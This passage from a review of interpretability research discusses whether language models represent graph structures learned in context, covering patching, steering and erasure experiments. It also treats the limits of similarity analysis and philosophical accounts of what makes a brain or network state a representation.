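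In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring so that the two graphs competed. When both graphs used the same words in equal proportion, some directions of activity showed the grid and others the ring. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend. The separation is suggestive, but the right angles between the two sets of directions are not evidence, because principal component analysis always produces directions at right angles. Simulating neighbour mixing with both graphs would show whether copying can produce the same pattern.

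They also intervened on the model's activity. In 200 pairs of prompts, one prompt came from the grid and the other from the ring, and both ended with the same word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues replaced the activity at the final word of one prompt with the activity from the other, then measured how far the predictions moved towards the other graph:

| Layer | Share of the preference transferred | Score for pairs absent from the receiving prompt |
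|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.60 | −2.8 |
| 26 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.0 |

A positive score in the last column means the model favoured neighbours from the other graph even though those pairs never appeared in the receiving prompt. In a separate test, adding the average difference between grid and ring activity to ring prompts moved predictions 45 per cent of the way towards the grid. Random directions and directions computed from shuffled labels had almost no effect.

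Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph's overall structure work together. The interventions are good evidence that the activity carries information about which graph the prompt uses, and that this information affects the output, but they are weaker evidence for a representation of overall structure. The transplanted activity came from a prompt that contained the missing pairs, so it could carry predictions that the model had already copied there. Near-complete transfer at layer 30 is also unsurprising in a model with 32 layers, because little processing remains. Both mechanisms may well operate, but these experiments do not rule out copying alone.

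### Present but not usable

A structure that helps with one task may be useless for another. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if it plays no causal role in the model's response there. They tested four open models on the same kind of walk. One of their measures was the correlation between words' distances in activity and the number of steps between them on the grid, which is RSA with the grid as its model matrix.

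The models predicted the next word well when they could continue the walk directly. They predicted it poorly when the walk was in a user's message and the prediction had to come a few tokens later. The layout was at least as clear in the second case, so a clear layout did not guarantee good predictions.

A second task required the models to use the layout. After the walk, they received examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. Copying from the walk would not work because the two words never appear next to each other in it. On the four-by-four grid, the models were right about 40 per cent of the time, well above the 6 per cent expected from guessing among 16 words, but they did poorly in most other versions. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75 per cent on the four-by-four grid,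 so the rule was not the main obstacle. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay on a line but failed on grids.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, made the layout more usable by preceding the test walk with up to 32 worked examples, each with its own walk and a different assignment of words to the grid. Accuracy on a similar two-step rule rose in all nine models tested. The examples did not make the layout clearer. A trained classifier identified neighbouring words equally well with and without them, and the distances between neighbours hardly changed.

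The examples changed where in the activity the layout appeared and how much it mattered. A classifier trained on activity recorded with the examples failed on activity recorded without them, so the layout had moved to different directions. Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that encoded the graph and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The extra damage was greater when the models had received examples. The researchers say the models made partial use of the layout, and that shortcuts such as eliminating candidate words also contributed to the improvement.

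Similarity analysis is seriously limited because moving a layout to new directions leaves its distances unchanged. RSA or variance partitioning could therefore give nearly the same result for a model that uses the layout and one that barely uses it. The amount of variance that a description uniquely explains doesn't show how much the model uses the layout either, because variance is a poor guide to importance.

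### From geometry to representation

Roskies calls the structures that RSA finds in brain scans provisional representations. A full representation needs a physical state that carries the content, a role in the system's behaviour, and the possibility of being wrong. Voxels do not meet the first requirement because they are units of measurement with no causal powers, but they serve as stand-ins that indicate where to look for the neurons responsible. Roskies considers the lack of evidence about the structure's role in behaviour a bigger problem, because RSA does not provide even a stand-in for that role.

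Links with behaviour can partly fill this gap. Roskies cites a study by Ian Charest and colleagues in which differences between people's brain geometries predicted differences in how they judged the similarity of familiar objects. This makes it more likely that the brain uses the structure, although the geometry and the judgements could still have a common cause. Roskies also points out that psychologists readily infer mental representations from reaction times, which are no more direct a measure of how the brain works.

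Two descriptions of an area's content can fit the same geometry but differ in what counts as an error. An area may respond to a cow-shaped mug much as it does to a cow. This response is a mistake if the area represents animals, but not if it represents things that look like animals. To choose between these descriptions, we would have to know how later stages use the signal, for example whether they treat the mug as something that might move.

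Dujmović and colleagues reject the idea that a geometry is itself a representation. They distinguish two philosophical views of content. Externalists hold that an internal state gets its content from its relation to the world, so two systems with the same geometry can represent different things, as the pixel network and the normal network did. Holists hold that content consists in the relations among a system's own states, so matching geometries are matching representations by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that even a holist must explain why the match between two systems can disappear with a different set of stimuli. Holism also leaves out what most neuroscientists want to know, such as whether a system recognises objects by their shape or by how their surfaces reflect light.

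Many researchers who study language models are more pragmatic. Matsutani and colleagues, following earlier work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, say that a model represents a property of the world if the property can be recovered from the model's activity and the activity carrying it helps cause the model's predictions. This definition avoids the dispute over the nature of content and can be tested. It also excludes structures that don't affect the model's predictions, which a similarity analysis cannot do.

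The pragmatic test can still give the wrong name to what a system represents. In the pixel network, a classifier could probably learn to recover "has fur" from the activity, because every furry category had its own pixel position. Erasing the directions the classifier relied on would probably reduce the network's accuracy. "Has fur" would then pass both parts of the test, although the network did not use fur. When two properties share the same directions of activity, intervening on those directions cannot show which property the system responds to. The researcher would also have to move the pixel while leaving the fur in place, and check which of the two the activity follows.
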